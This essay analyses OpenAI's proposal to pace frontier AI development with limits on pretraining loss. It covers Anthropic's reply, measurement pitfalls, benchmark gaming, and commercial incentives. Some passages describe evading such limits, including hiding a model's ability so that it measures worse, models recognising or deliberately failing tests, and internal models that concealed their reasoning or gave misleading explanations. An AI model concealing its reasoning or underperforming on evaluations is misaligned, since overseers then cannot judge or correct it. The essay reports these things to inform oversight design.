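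But the older rate averages over a very uneven period. GPT-4's loss was 0.08 below GPT-3.5's, a drop that would have taken more than three and a half years at 0.022 a year, and progress then mostly stopped until GPT-5.3. The recent speed is therefore less extraordinary than "seven times" suggests when compared with the step to GPT-4 instead of the whole period.

OpenAI attributes the steep fall in 2026 mainly to long-term investment in research and computing power, and only partly to automation, according to Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Calls For Common AI Safety Limits*. Pachocki expects automation to matter more soon. OpenAI had been giving its models open mathematical problems for over a year before it upgraded to the model at 0.76, and then solutions began to arrive one after another. He thinks deep learning could change just as suddenly, because researchers in that field have often overlooked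 simple ideas for years. He writes that AI could set off a rapid series of fundamental advances in pretraining "as soon as 2027".

### Common limits and four conceded weaknesses

Pachocki proposes "common limits, based on perplexity and other measurements". Developers would promise not to cross a limit until they reached a stated milestone in understanding and monitoring AI, such as a successor to today's monitors of written reasoning. He would like an industry standard to set the first limit and, eventually, a framework for setting later ones. Altman endorsed the idea.

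PYMNTS's *OpenAI Pitches Perplexity Score to Set AI Safety Limits* points out that the essay doesn't give a first limit or a date. IBTimes' *OpenAI Chief Scientist Proposes Industry AI Limits Tied to Perplexity Intelligence Metric* (2026) cites a Reuters report that the milestone, how to measure it and who would verify it are also unspecified. So far, OpenAI has proposed a unit of measurement and a general kind of rule.

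Pachocki is candid about the unit's faults. Mint's *Explained* quotes the four that he lists:

- developers test on different text and train on different mixtures of data, so their figures are hard to compare;
- perplexity doesn't correspond to any task that people care about;
- it leaves out advances made after pretraining, above all step-by-step reasoning;
- nobody knows the lowest loss that is possible.

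Loss cannot fall below some unknown floor, because no predictor can be certain what comes next in a real text. A programmer might have called a variable "total" or "sum", and nothing earlier in the file settles which. As models approach the floor, Pachocki expects smaller falls in loss to bring larger leaps in ability. Suppose a developer cuts its model's loss from 0.76 to 0.70. That is about 13 per cent of the removable error if the floor is 0.30, but nearly 38 per cent if it is 0.60. Limits at 0.75, 0.70 and 0.65 would look evenly spaced, but the last step might bring a far larger gain in ability than the one before.

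### Comparing one developer with another

Loss per token depends on the tokenizer, the program that cuts text into tokens, and each developer chooses its own. The same predictor could have a loss of 0.8 per token with tokens that average four bytes and 1.0 with tokens that average five, because longer tokens contain more text to predict. That difference of 0.2 is about as large as the whole improvement from GPT-3.5 to the models below 0.8, yet the predictor is equally good in both cases. Its loss per byte is 0.2 with either tokenizer, or about 0.29 bits per byte after dividing by the natural logarithm of 2.

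Microsoft has already avoided this problem once. In a statement reproduced by Zvi Mowshowitz, Mustafa Suleyman, who runs Microsoft's AI division, reports a log-perplexity of 0.819 for the company's MAI-2 Base. Microsoft measured it on OpenAI's test set, with OpenAI's permission, and uses the same tokenizer, so the two companies' figures are directly comparable. Suleyman puts his model in the same range as the base model of GPT-5.6 Sol. He calls the access to OpenAI's test set a special case and suggests that developers may have to report bits per byte on other test sets in future.

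Measuring loss in bits per byte corrects for token length but not for the choice of text. OpenAI's snapshot consists of code, so a developer that trains heavily on code should do well on it. If a developer trains more on biology papers, the snapshot could understate its models' ability in biology, where people worry about weapons. *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal* (Larsen, Lifland and Westover, 2026) says a reasonable third party could fairly easily assemble a shared dataset. Getting developers to agree on its contents would probably be harder, because each would know which mix of code, medicine and ordinary conversation made its own models look furthest from the limit.

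### Anthropic's reply

On 4 December Anthropic published *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, a reply to Pachocki's article by its co-founder and chief science officer, Jared Kaplan (2026). Kaplan calls the article a valuable contribution and shares Anthropic's own pretraining loss curve in return. He plots the two companies' curves on separate charts, and both fall over time. Readers can compare the curves' shapes more safely than their heights, because the heights depend on each company's text and tokenizer.

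Kaplan accepts much of the case for the measure. He calls loss "an excellent research tool", which can forecast how strong a model will be after pretraining. He was the lead author of *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models* (2020), which found that loss falls in a regular way as developers increase the size of a model, its data and its computing power. In a simple form of such a law, each tenfold increase in computing power removes a fixed share of the loss above the floor. Suppose that share is a fifth, the floor is 0.50 and a small run reaches 1.00. Runs with 10, 100 and 1,000 times the computing power should then reach 0.90, 0.82 and 0.76. The developer could therefore estimate the largest run's final loss before paying for it.

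Kaplan wants to avoid recursive self-improvement without human oversight, and he thinks pretraining loss has drawbacks for this purpose that a complete system of pacing would have to make up for. He stresses that loss measures only how well a raw model compresses text and doesn't depend on reinforcement learning. A company could therefore greatly improve its reinforcement learning, and end up with much better automated researchers, without changing its pretraining loss.

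Alongside loss, Kaplan considers Anthropic's trend on the Epoch Capabilities Index, which does reflect later training. Epoch AI's *Epoch Capabilities Index* combines many benchmarks into a single scale, and Anthropic has an internal version. *Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI)*, a set of technical notes, explains that the method comes from item response theory, which examiners developed to compare people who sat different tests. Each model gets a capability *C*, and each benchmark a difficulty *D* and a slope *a*. A computer chooses the values so that the formula

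expected score = 1 / (1 + *e*^(−*a*(*C* − *D*)))

comes as close as possible to the real scores. With a slope of 0.1 and a difficulty of 150, a model with a capability of 150 should score 50 per cent, and one with 160 should score 73 per cent. Since every benchmark sits on the same scale, two models can have comparable ratings even if nobody gave them all the same tests.

METR measured the doubling of Anthropic's pace on this index, comparing progress since October 2025 with the rate from March 2024 until then. The uncertainty interval runs from about 1.3 to 3 times the earlier rate. Mowshowitz reports that the estimate rose from about 1.7 to about 1.9 when METR included recent internal models. An index that covers only public models can therefore lag behind the frontier, as a published loss curve would if developers left out their newest model.

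The two companies disagree less than their exchange might suggest, and mainly over how much limits should rely on pretraining loss. Pachocki wants limits based on perplexity "and other measurements", and Kaplan says he is eager to work on shared measurements. *Anthropic：已就前沿模型发展节奏问题与OpenAI进行了交流* (2026), from the Chinese news agency CLS (财联社), reports that the companies have discussed the pace of frontier model development.

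Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*, from September, also proposes tracking how much AI research AI itself performs, how well people oversee AI agents, and how a company divides its computing power. These measures are closer to what Kaplan wants to prevent than any property of a raw model is, but they are harder for an outsider to check because someone has to judge, for instance, whether an agent led a piece of work or only carried it out.

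### Progress that the curve doesn't register

OpenAI's curve is good evidence for Kaplan's point about reinforcement learning. GPT-4 and GPT-5.2 lie close together on it, although they are nearly three years apart and GPT-5.2 can do much that GPT-4 could not. Mowshowitz concludes that OpenAI's progress from 2023 to late 2025 came almost entirely from post-training and the shift to reasoning models. The exception was GPT-4.5, a larger model that scores about as well as the much later GPT-5.5.

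The flat stretch was partly a choice. Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?* cites Epoch AI's estimate that GPT-5 used less computing power in pretraining than its predecessor. OpenAI was short of chips, and researchers had found cheaper ways to improve a model than making it bigger.

Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up* dates a 90 per cent acceleration in the index to April 2024, roughly when reasoning models arrived. Someone who watched only loss would have thought that progress stalled in 2024 and took off in 2026, two years after the first acceleration on the index.

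If developers had agreed in 2023 not to push pretraining loss more than slightly below GPT-4's, the limit would apparently have blocked GPT-4.5, which many people found disappointing, but allowed OpenAI to build everything that led to GPT-5.2.

Pachocki replies that pretraining creates the abilities and later methods bring out what is already there. GPT-4 could already reason productively in steps, which is why OpenAI went on to develop that skill. If he is right, loss measures a model's potential, and a limit on how low loss can go would also limit what post-training could eventually achieve.

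A limit on pretraining loss might cap capabilities only at a very high level. Larsen and colleagues find it plausible that existing pretrained models are already good enough for post-training alone to turn one into a superhuman AI researcher, which could then probably build still smarter systems under the same loss limit. Nobody knows whether they are right. But nearly three years of large gains at about the same loss suggest that developers can improve capabilities a lot without lowering pretraining loss, and the limit would give them a strong reason to pursue such gains.

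The boundary between the stages is also becoming less clear, as OpenAI acknowledges. If a company mixed reinforcement learning into pretraining, someone would have to decide which version of the model counted as the raw one.

### Whether the bend is real

Toby Ord worries that the curve's shape is an artefact of the measurement. Mowshowitz doubts this but thinks it's possible, and adds that OpenAI admits the held-out dataset is small. In a dataset that small, a few files that newer models happen to predict well could noticeably change the average.

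A change of tokenizer could also have distorted the curve. OpenAI used one tokenizer for GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 and a different one, with a larger vocabulary, from GPT-4o onwards. If OpenAI didn't correct for this, and the new tokens were 5 per cent longer on its code, a model as good as GPT-4 would have scored about 0.96 instead of 0.91. The curve might then have hidden some real progress in 2024. This could explain the flat stretch, but not the fall in 2026 unless OpenAI changed tokenizers again.

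The test set might also have become easier for newer models. It is a fixed snapshot of OpenAI's code, and the company could now be training on other code that the same engineers wrote in the same style. Microsoft's result is slight evidence against this, because MAI-2 Base scored about as well as Sol's base model, and Microsoft's training data presumably contains less of OpenAI's code, though the companies' long collaboration makes this uncertain.

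Better evidence of the acceleration comes from outside the curve. METR found a similar change of pace at Anthropic at about the same time, using a different measure, and OpenAI's recent models can plainly do things that earlier ones couldn't. The acceleration is therefore probably real, even if the estimate of its exact size is wrong. The exact size matters for a limit, because at a rate of 0.156 a year, an error of 0.02 in a model's score is equivalent to about a month and a half of progress.

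### Which abilities come with a lower loss

Pachocki emphasises that nobody could have said in advance which abilities would appear at which loss. Eliezer Yudkowsky of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute said the same more bluntly when the figures came out. OpenAI noticed the association between a loss of 0.76 and new mathematics afterwards, and Mowshowitz objects that it doesn't show that the lower loss caused the results, since everything about the models was improving at once.

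A steady fall in loss can produce a sudden new ability if a task has many steps. Suppose a proof takes 200 steps and one wrong step ruins it. A model that gets each step right 97 per cent of the time will complete the proof about once in 450 attempts. At 99 per cent, it will succeed about once in seven or eight. Each step is only slightly more reliable, but someone who looks only at finished proofs sees an ability appear suddenly. To predict this, a developer would need to know how many steps the task has and how reliable each step becomes at a given loss. The developer knows neither for a task that nobody has thought of testing.

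Loss also doesn't show whether a model is honest or has good judgement. Researchers at Google DeepMind say that a low score doesn't prove accuracy, according to PYMNTS. A model that predicts human writing well will also predict the mistakes people commonly make in it.

So the curve gives developers no basis for choosing between 0.72 and 0.70 as a limit. How much this matters depends on why one wants a limit. It matters little to Larsen and colleagues, because they think alignment, security and society's preparations are already inadequate. For them, almost any number just below today's best would do. Someone who wants evidence of a particular danger before accepting a delay, as Zuckerberg seems to, can't get it from loss. Pachocki takes a position between these, arguing that surprising abilities are likely somewhere below 0.70 and that developers should have better monitoring before they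 find out which. That is a reasonable argument for some limit, but choosing the number would still be a matter of judgement.

### Looking worse on purpose

Under a limit based on pretraining loss, a developer might cheat by making a very capable model look worse at predicting text than it is, whereas in an ordinary benchmark contest, companies want their models to look better than they are.

In an extreme example from Larsen and colleagues, a developer could train a highly capable model that never produces the letter Z. The first Z in the test text would have a probability of zero, so the measured perplexity would be infinite. Auditors would notice that at once, but a much smaller change could be enough to pass. Suppose a company's model has a true loss of 0.69 and the limit is 0.70. If the model gave one token in a hundred about a third of the probability it otherwise would, its measured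 loss would rise by 0.011 to 0.701, and it would pass.

It would sometimes be hard to tell whether a company had cheated. It might have good technical reasons to change its tokenizer, to train models to predict several tokens at once, or to use data that happens to worsen their predictions on the test text. Larsen and colleagues therefore want technical auditors who can read the training code and inspect the data. The auditors might also train a suspect model a little further, to bring out any ability its developer had hidden. This should work against crude tricks, since a model that has learned a subject usually needs little extra training to show it. It would work less well if the auditors didn't know what to look for.

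A company could also obey the limit while finding better training methods in small experiments and saving them for when the limit is lifted. Larsen and colleagues warn that others might steal the unused methods, or that the company might break the agreement and catch up quickly with the old trend. The unused methods resemble the overhang of unused computing power, but they are much easier to steal than a data centre. Larsen and colleagues would add limits on research into pretraining methods. Even without those, they favour Pachocki's proposal, provided that a reasonable third party judges compliance, because developers could start with an imperfect standard and amend it.

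### Loss, computing power, indices and tasks

Governments already use a simpler measure, the amount of computation used in training. The EU's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses systemic risk if its developer used more than 10²⁵ arithmetic operations to train it. California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act defines a frontier model by a threshold ten times as high, 10²⁶ operations, and counts later training toward the total. Developers who cross these thresholds take on duties such as assessing risks, publishing information and reporting serious incidents, but neither law requires them to stay below the threshold.

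| Measure | Known before training | Comparable across developers | Hard to game | Tied to harm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pretraining loss | Roughly, from smaller runs | Only on shared text, in bits per byte | Only with capable auditors | Weakly |
| Training compute | Yes | Yes, once everyone counts the same operations | Fairly, but better methods make it obsolete | Very weakly |
| Epoch Capabilities Index | No | Yes, if developers submit their internal models | Fairly, because it uses many benchmarks | Weakly |
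| Task evaluations | No | If the definition fixes the tools, effort and scoring | No, if a model can hide its ability | Strongly, for the harm in question |

Training compute does best on the first two tests. A developer has to book the chips, so it knows the total in advance, and an operation is the same unit at every company. But researchers keep finding ways to do more with each operation. If training methods become three times as efficient every year, as in Anthropic's policy example, then in two years 10²⁶ operations will produce a model that would take nine times as many today. A fixed limit on compute therefore loosens as methods improve, but a limit on loss doesn't, because a better method produces a lower loss from the same compute. A METR employee who posts as Tenobrus, speaking for himself, prefers perplexity to compute for this reason, although he isn't sure it is exactly the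 right measure for pacing.

This has already happened to some extent. According to an Anthropic statement reported by 财联社, most of the Claude models released in 2026, including some that advanced the frontier, took fewer than 10²⁶ operations to train. If that total includes everything California counts, several of the world's most capable models fall outside the state's definition of a frontier model, though the EU's lower threshold may still cover them. Compute thresholds remain useful for exempting small companies from paperwork, since hardly anyone could train a dangerous model with a tiny fraction of that compute, but they are a poor indicator of which large developer is ahead.

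The index is better at that, and unlike loss it reflects gains from post-training. But the developer needs at least a usable version of the model before it can be rated, and by then the money is spent and its staff may already be using the model. The ratings are also uncertain. Epoch AI gives Google's Gemini 3 Pro 154 points, with an interval from about 151.5 to 158.4, so a limit of 155 would have led to the same argument as METR's estimates for Sol. A model could also exceed such a limit by getting better at chemistry homework, while one that was excellent at breaking into networks but mediocre at most other things stayed below it.

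Only tests of particular tasks can distinguish those two models. These tests come late, and a model may recognise them or deliberately fail them. But a browser break-in is itself a danger, whereas a loss of 0.70 is at most a reason to expect a break-in.

Developers could use loss to decide when to run the other tests. If a company forecast that its next run would end below an agreed loss, it would have to tell the other developers before starting, and test the model for dangerous abilities at fixed points during training instead of only at the end. A false alarm would lead to some weeks of unnecessary testing, so the exact threshold would matter less than it does for a halt. The rule would still miss a company that took last year's pretrained model and spent a year on reinforcement learning. Such a model would have to be tested on a different trigger, such as every threefold increase in post-training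 compute, or at fixed time intervals.

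## How money shapes definitions, tests and promises

A company's own engineers would forecast its model's loss, and a forecast slightly above the agreed threshold would save the company weeks of extra testing. The engineers might be honest, but developers also write most of the definitions, run most of the tests and decide when to keep their promises, and very large sums now depend on the results.

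### The clause that put a price on AGI

When Microsoft first invested in OpenAI in 2019, OpenAI needed money for computing power but said building a product would mean changing its focus. It agreed instead to license some of its "pre-AGI technologies" to Microsoft, as Willison (2026) recounts in *Tracking the history of the now-deceased OpenAI Microsoft AGI clause*. If OpenAI built AGI, Microsoft would lose its commercial rights to the technology, and OpenAI's board would decide when that had happened.

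This suited OpenAI's stated mission that AGI should benefit everyone. It also gave OpenAI a reason to declare AGI early and Microsoft a reason to deny it, and the definition in OpenAI's Charter was too vague to settle the argument. Fortune (2025) reported that Microsoft worried that OpenAI would declare AGI prematurely.

The two companies seem to have dealt with the problem by adding a profit requirement to the definition. According to documents obtained by The Information, under a 2023 agreement OpenAI would have achieved AGI only when its systems could generate the maximum profits its earliest investors were entitled to, about $100 billion. The Decoder describes this as an addition to the Charter's standard, so a system would have to outperform people at most valuable work and also be able to generate those profits.

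A model that could do every office job might therefore not have met the definition if OpenAI had no way to make enough money from it. The test makes no sense as a definition of intelligence, but it was a sensible repayment clause because it let Microsoft recover its investment before losing its rights. Accountants can also check profits, but the test concerned what the systems were able to earn rather than what they had earned, so someone would still have had to make a forecast.

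OpenAI (2025) announced in October that an independent expert panel would have to verify any declaration of AGI. Microsoft would keep its rights to models and products until 2032 whether or not the panel verified AGI, but its rights to OpenAI's confidential research methods would end when the panel did so or in 2030, whichever came first. OpenAI would have to share revenue with Microsoft until the panel verified AGI. If OpenAI owed Microsoft a fifth of $50 billion in annual revenue, each extra year the panel took to decide would cost OpenAI $10 billion. The panel was an improvement because OpenAI could no longer be the sole judge of its own claim, but the announcement gave no definition for the panel to apply.

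Six months later the companies changed the terms again. OpenAI (2026) announced that its payments would continue through 2030 "independent of OpenAI's technology progress", up to a total cap. Willison takes this to mean that the AGI clause no longer applies, and Exame's *OpenAI e Microsoft enterram contrato para AGI antes mesmo da sua criação* (2026) adds that the panel and any duty to declare AGI are gone too. OpenAI's stated reasons were simplicity and certainty. The Decoder's *OpenAI and Microsoft rewrite their deal* mentions a more immediate one: OpenAI wanted to sell its products through Amazon's cloud, and Microsoft thought this might break their contract.

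Microsoft and OpenAI, with excellent lawyers and billions of dollars at stake, tried for years to tie a contract to a level of AI capability and ended up using calendar dates. Dates are precise, but they don't measure capability. This should worry anyone who wants to tie a safety limit to capability, although the two companies had less reason than safety researchers do to keep trying.

A company's financial incentives don't always favour the same answer. OpenAI stood to gain from saying that it had reached AGI, but its safety framework adds costs whenever the company says a model has reached a threshold.

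Altman called AGI "a very sloppy term" in January 2025 and "not a super-useful term" that summer. Max Tegmark, president of the Future of Life Institute, replied that abandoning the term was a way for OpenAI to avoid regulation while it built increasingly powerful models. The Enlightened Spectator, in *Artificial General Intelligence*, considers both this explanation and the possibility that OpenAI had honestly learned how poor the term was, and does not choose between them. Altman was right about the term, whatever his motive. If OpenAI merely wanted to stay vague, it is hard to see why it later published its pretraining losses, which help its competitors.

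### Promises that depend on competitors

In April 2025 OpenAI added a clause about competitors to its Preparedness Framework. If another developer released a high-risk system without comparable safeguards, OpenAI wrote in its announcement, "we may adjust our requirements". It would first have to confirm rigorously that this had happened, acknowledge the adjustment publicly, and judge that it "does not meaningfully add to the overall risk of severe harm". It would also have to keep its own safeguards more protective than the other developer's. Rodriguez's summary of the clause as permission to cut corners if someone else does is fair about the pressure behind it but leaves out these conditions.

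OpenAI reasons that a competitor's careless release raises the risk everyone already faces and limits what OpenAI's own safeguards can achieve. If two models are equally good at helping someone break into a network and one of them will help anybody, restricting the other achieves little, because attackers will use the unrestricted one. But if OpenAI's model is better, attackers have a reason to prefer it, so its safeguards still matter. This reasoning hardly applies to models that act dangerously by themselves, since two badly controlled models are worse than one.

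Several developers could also each relax their own rules, concluding that this would add little to the total risk, and together add a lot. The clause shouldn't lead companies to keep undercutting one another, because OpenAI has to stay more protective than the competitor it is responding to. But it does allow OpenAI to lower its safeguards to just above those of the least careful company.

Anthropic wrote in its 2023 policy that it would "commit to pause the scaling and/or delay the deployment of new models" whenever its safety procedures fell behind. In February 2026 it withdrew that promise for cases where it lacks a significant lead over its competitors. In the new policy, Anthropic argues that if careful developers stopped alone, "the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace", and the careful ones would lose their ability to do safety research. Kaplan told Time magazine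 that unilateral commitments made little sense "if competitors are blazing ahead".

Competitors were just as free to move ahead in 2023, so a critic can reasonably ask what Anthropic had learned since then, apart from how much a pause would cost. Anthropic could answer that it had hoped other companies and governments would adopt similar rules, and they mostly hadn't. Chris Painter of METR told Time that he found the change understandable but feared that without a fixed threshold, the danger might grow slowly, with no single moment that caused alarm.

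Anthropic has since accepted some delays that it was no longer bound to accept. Amodei wrote in October that by holding Mythos back from February to June the company had probably given up "a significant chunk of a several-month model lead", according to Tech Trenches. This is some evidence that Anthropic dropped the promise because it had come to disagree with it, rather than because it was unwilling to give up some of its lead for the sake of caution. But holding back a release isn't the same as pausing development, and competitors deciding whether to wait can't rely on a company that decides case by case.

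Both companies also judge for themselves whether their conditions hold. Anthropic has to decide whether it has a significant lead, although its competitors may not have released their best models. Investors like to hear that the lead is large, but under the policy a large lead would oblige Anthropic to wait.

### Tests chosen by the companies they rank

Developers use benchmark scores in both research and advertising, and they have some influence over which benchmarks people take seriously. In 2024, for example, OpenAI helped create SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 programming problems from real open-source projects, by having programmers screen out faulty problems from an older set. In February 2026, OpenAI stopped reporting scores on the benchmark and advised other developers to do the same.

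OpenAI had audited 138 of the benchmark's 500 problems, which its models often failed. It found that at least 59.4 per cent of these, or about 82 problems, had flawed tests that reject correct solutions. That is 16 per cent of the full benchmark. If those tests rejected every correct solution, a model that solved every problem honestly would score about 84 per cent, and the best models already scored about 81 per cent. OpenAI also found that frontier models had seen some of the benchmark's problems in training.

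OpenAI was probably right to retire the benchmark. Epoch AI, which doesn't sell a model, also rated it as flawed in September. OpenAI had something to gain from the decision, because Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 had scored about 81 per cent on the benchmark and OpenAI's GPT-5.2 about 80, but that difference amounts to only four or five problems.

The audit's design is easier to criticise. OpenAI examined problems that models failed, an efficient way to find tests that reject correct solutions. But this approach would have missed tests that accept wrong solutions, which make models look better than they are. An auditor with no stake in the scores would also want to check a sample of the problems that models passed.

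OpenAI at first recommended a newer benchmark, SWE-bench Pro, and later withdrew its support for that as well. We can't tell from the withdrawals alone whether OpenAI was discarding tests until it found one that suited it, or correcting its advice after finding faults, as an honest tester should.

*The Leaderboard Illusion* (Singh et al., 2025) examines selective reporting on Chatbot Arena, a website where visitors compare answers from two unnamed models and vote for the better one. The site turns these votes into ratings. A few companies could test many versions of a model privately and publish only the best result. Meta tested 27 versions in the months before it released Llama 4 in April 2025.

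Choosing the best of many results raises a rating even when the models are equally good. If all 27 versions were equally good and each rating had a standard error of 10 points, the highest rating would be about 20 points too high on average. Singh and colleagues also estimated that Google and OpenAI had each received about a fifth of the data from the site, while 83 open-weight models together received less than a third. A company with more data can train its models on the kinds of questions that visitors ask.

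The site's operators disputed some of the figures. They said they had been open about allowing private tests, and that votes cast after a model's release would correct for a lucky start. They are right that later votes reduce the effect of luck. If only a quarter of a model's votes came from the lucky private test, a 20-point bonus would shrink to 5. But later votes do not correct for a model that its developer has tuned to please the site's visitors. Meta had entered a version of Llama 4 tuned for conversation, which ranked second, and the version it released to the public did much worse. The operators then said they would tighten their rules. They have since turned the site into a company that sells evaluations to developers whose models it ranks.

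Under a capability limit, a developer could use the same trick in reverse by testing 27 versions of a model and reporting the weakest. Developers could prevent this by registering each test before running it and publishing all the results, as medical researchers are supposed to do with clinical trials.

### What Anthropic told investors

On 26 October 2026, Anthropic filed its prospectus for selling shares to the public. According to the prospectus, *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), the company is a public benefit corporation, so its directors must balance shareholders' financial interests against the interests of people its conduct affects and against its stated purpose of developing advanced AI responsibly. An independent trust can elect most of the directors, and a company owned by the founders holds 50.1 per cent of the votes on most other matters.

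Outside shareholders therefore can't vote to make Anthropic hurry, but its finances still put it under pressure to do so. *Anthropic warns AI may pose ‘existential risks to humanity’ in IPO filing* (Wang and Soni, 2026) describes a draft in which the company said that new models drive usage and therefore revenue, and that a "continuous and overlapping cadence" of releases is inherent to staying at the frontier. Yeni Şafak's *Anthropic IPO faces commoditization risks* reports that models less than six months old brought in more than 80 per cent of the latest quarter's revenue. Customers can also leave quickly. The Irish Times' *The story of AI giant Anthropic in three numbers* (2026) reports that 83 per cent of revenue in the first half of the year came from usage rather than subscriptions.

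A short delay looks affordable for Anthropic. Mowshowitz reports in *Anthropic Files Its S-1* that the company's revenue was $16.8 billion in the third quarter, or about $1.3 billion a week. If customers spent a tenth less for six weeks because the next model was late, Anthropic would lose about $800 million in revenue. At the end of June it had more than $131 billion in cash and short-term investments.

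Stopping for a year would be much harder. Anthropic owes about $450 billion under cloud computing contracts over the next seven to ten years, or $45 billion to $64 billion a year, and it can't cancel most of them. Its revenue in the twelve months to the end of September was only $35 billion, though a full year at the third quarter's rate would bring in about $67 billion. NDTV Profit's *Anthropic S-1 Confronts Doomsday* explains that many of these costs are fixed while the revenue depends on usage. Anthropic has in effect committed to spending that makes sense only if customers keep wanting its newest models.

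Anthropic also presented safety to investors as a commercial risk, warning that its safety measures "could slow our capability gains" compared with less constrained competitors. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Says Model-Theft Safeguards Delayed Frontier Training by More Than a Month* (2026) reports that Anthropic cited its own postponed training run as an example and said that such measures might affect revenue growth. The earlier draft described the returns on safety spending as unclear. In a sample week in July, Anthropic devoted about 6 per cent of its AI research computing power to safety work.

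In the filing, Anthropic also told investors that Amodei's call to pace the frontier "does not describe our own model development or release timelines". Mowshowitz concludes that Anthropic won't pace itself alone, except by admitting embedded evaluators. He adds that its core business plan is to "close the loop", meaning recursive self-improvement, and that it expects to lose to its rivals if it doesn't. So Anthropic wants a limit on a process it tells investors it needs. The two positions are consistent if the limit applies to everyone, because Anthropic would then lose much less ground by obeying it. Without such a limit, its business plan gives it a reason to keep pursuing recursive self-improvement.

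The warnings in Anthropic's prospectus are a poor guide to what its executives privately fear or intend. Investors can sue over misleading statements and omissions, so lawyers list every risk they can think of. Jay Ritter, a finance professor who studies share offerings, told CBS News in *Anthropic's IPO filing lists 93 pages of risks* that companies commonly disclose a sprawling set of risks. The sentence about timelines may be there mainly to stop investors from claiming later that Anthropic misled them about its schedule.

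The same threat of lawsuits makes plain statements of fact more believable. Tech Trenches complains that Anthropic described the delay as a risk when addressing investors in October and as safety leadership when addressing the public in November. But Tech Trenches accepts that something was delayed, because a false statement in a prospectus would be dangerous for the company. Both descriptions can be true, since a delay may cost shareholders money and make other people safer.

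Securities law can also discourage openness. When OpenAI published its loss curve in November, Mowshowitz wanted Anthropic to publish one too, but expected it might have to wait until 14 December, when restrictions on its public statements after its share listing would end. He also thought a new figure might invite lawsuits over its absence from the prospectus. Anthropic published its curve on 4 December. Either the rules were less of an obstacle than he feared or the company accepted some legal risk, and in both cases it will be harder to blame the rules if Anthropic withholds a similar figure in future.

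### When caution pays

Money also gives developers reasons to be careful. Amodei has argued that businesses want models they can easily control and understand, according to Semafor's *Anthropic reportedly preparing for IPO* (2025). Two business customers now provide about a fifth of Anthropic's revenue. The company warns that it might discover a new ability only after release and have to "withdraw, retrain, or modify deployed models at significant expense", as The New Republic's *Anthropic’s Customers Are Also Its Test Subjects* reports. A few more weeks of testing would be a good investment if they could prevent that.

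Courts could make careless developers pay for some of the harm they cause, and Anthropic told investors that people might sue it over harm from its models. Insurers could strengthen this incentive by inspecting developers and charging careless ones more, just as they charge more for a building without sprinklers. Premiums can only have this effect if insurers offer cover, and in late 2025 the Financial Times reported that several large American insurers were asking regulators for permission to exclude AI from their policies.

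A developer can also suffer for its competitors' mistakes. According to Boston 25 News' *Risks spelled out for Anthropic investors include blowback from runaway AI*, Anthropic warned that a serious incident at any frontier developer could bring public backlash and sweeping regulation on the whole industry. This risk gives each company a reason to want the others to be careful, and may explain some of the interest in common standards. It gives a company less reason to be careful itself, because that company would bear the whole cost of its caution while its competitors shared the benefit.

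Talented researchers are scarce, which gives them some power over their employers. Amodei's Race to the Top relies partly on this. In *AI's rebellion phase*, Fried and Mills (2026) report that a small group of elite scientists is challenging executives and shaping policy at OpenAI and other companies, and that any deal the companies make on AI policy will also have to satisfy these scientists. A company that lost ten of its best researchers over safety might fall further behind than one that waited six weeks, though waiting too long might drive other researchers away.

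Employees' objections became more urgent in the autumn. On 24 November Axios reported on interviews with more than two dozen sources, summarised in Allen (2026), *AI employees sound alarm*. The sources said that many employees at Anthropic and OpenAI no longer believed the companies could safely release their strongest internal models, and that some wanted all training of new models to stop. International Business Times UK's *AI Staffers at Anthropic and OpenAI Reportedly Warn* adds that some of these models had concealed their reasoning or given misleading explanations in tests, and that employees feared their leaders would put profits first.

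OpenAI replied that it had adopted new safety requirements that could slow releases. Anthropic said that "keeping a model internal doesn't make it safe" and that it might hold back "even when it costs us".

Two dozen anonymous people are a small share of the workforce, since Anthropic alone employs about 5,300, and those who talk to reporters may be more worried than their colleagues. But they know about models that outsiders haven't seen. Many presumably own shares in their employers and would lose money if training stopped, which makes their warnings more credible than a similar warning from a competitor.

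### Telling motive from disagreement

Critics often point to timing. Tech Trenches lists Anthropic's public warnings beside its product launches and fundraising, and finds that every warning this year came close to one or the other. Its author admits that this doesn't prove intent. If a company has one such event a month, and "close" means within ten days on either side, about two-thirds of randomly chosen dates would be close to an event. The pattern would be stronger evidence of intent if the company had few launches, or if it had moved a warning to coincide with a launch or fundraising round.

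A more useful check would be to look at which way a company changes its own rules. If honest reconsideration were equally likely to make a rule stricter or looser, six changes in a row would all loosen the rules in the company's favour only about once in 64 cases. Someone would have to count every change, including those that attracted no attention, and decide whether each one made the rules stricter or looser. The equal odds are only an assumption, because new evidence might support looser rules several times in a row.

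According to Tech Trenches, Anthropic's draft bill, which leaked in October, would have let the government seek to halt a model only through a judge and only when there was an imminent risk of very serious harm. Amodei's public proposal six weeks later went much further. The company may have changed its mind, or it may have asked Congress for what it thought could pass. Internal messages from those weeks could show which explanation is right, but a company would normally release them only under a court order.

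The dispute between OpenAI and Anthropic over pretraining loss would be easier to test if each company published its models' results on both the loss measure and the capability index, using the same test material, along with the limit it would accept on each. If each company preferred the measure that put its own models further from a limit, commercial motive would be a plausible explanation. If OpenAI continued to support a loss limit that would stop its own next model before Anthropic's, that would be good evidence that it was sincere.

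Money can't explain all of the disagreement, because people with the same employer disagree too. *OpenAI and Anthropic Employees Are Reportedly Clashing With Company Leaders* (Wright, 2026) describes a split between researchers who are confident that people will always be able to control AI and others who think training should already have stopped. It would help to compare these researchers with well-informed people who own no shares, such as METR's investigators. If shareholders were consistently more relaxed than outsiders who had seen the same evidence, money would probably be affecting their judgement.

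People whose judgment is influenced by money might not notice the influence. An executive can sincerely believe that releasing the next model is best for the world and also stand to become much richer from the release. Internal messages would then reveal no hidden motive. Independent assessors with access to the models and the authority to decide would be more useful than an inquiry into what the executive thinks. They should work from a published definition, unlike the panel that was to verify AGI.

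## Pauses, delays and proposals for binding limits

In 2026, developers rather than independent assessors made nearly all the decisions to wait, and they also chose the conditions for going ahead again. Outsiders can usually see whether a model is on sale, but they have to rely on the company's account of most of what happens before that.

### What developers held back

| Decision | What stopped | What went on | Condition for going ahead | Stated cost | What outsiders can check |
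|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic restricts Mythos (April) | General release | Use by selected partners and staff | A version without the cyber abilities, released in June | "A significant chunk" of a lead of several months | Whether the model is on sale |
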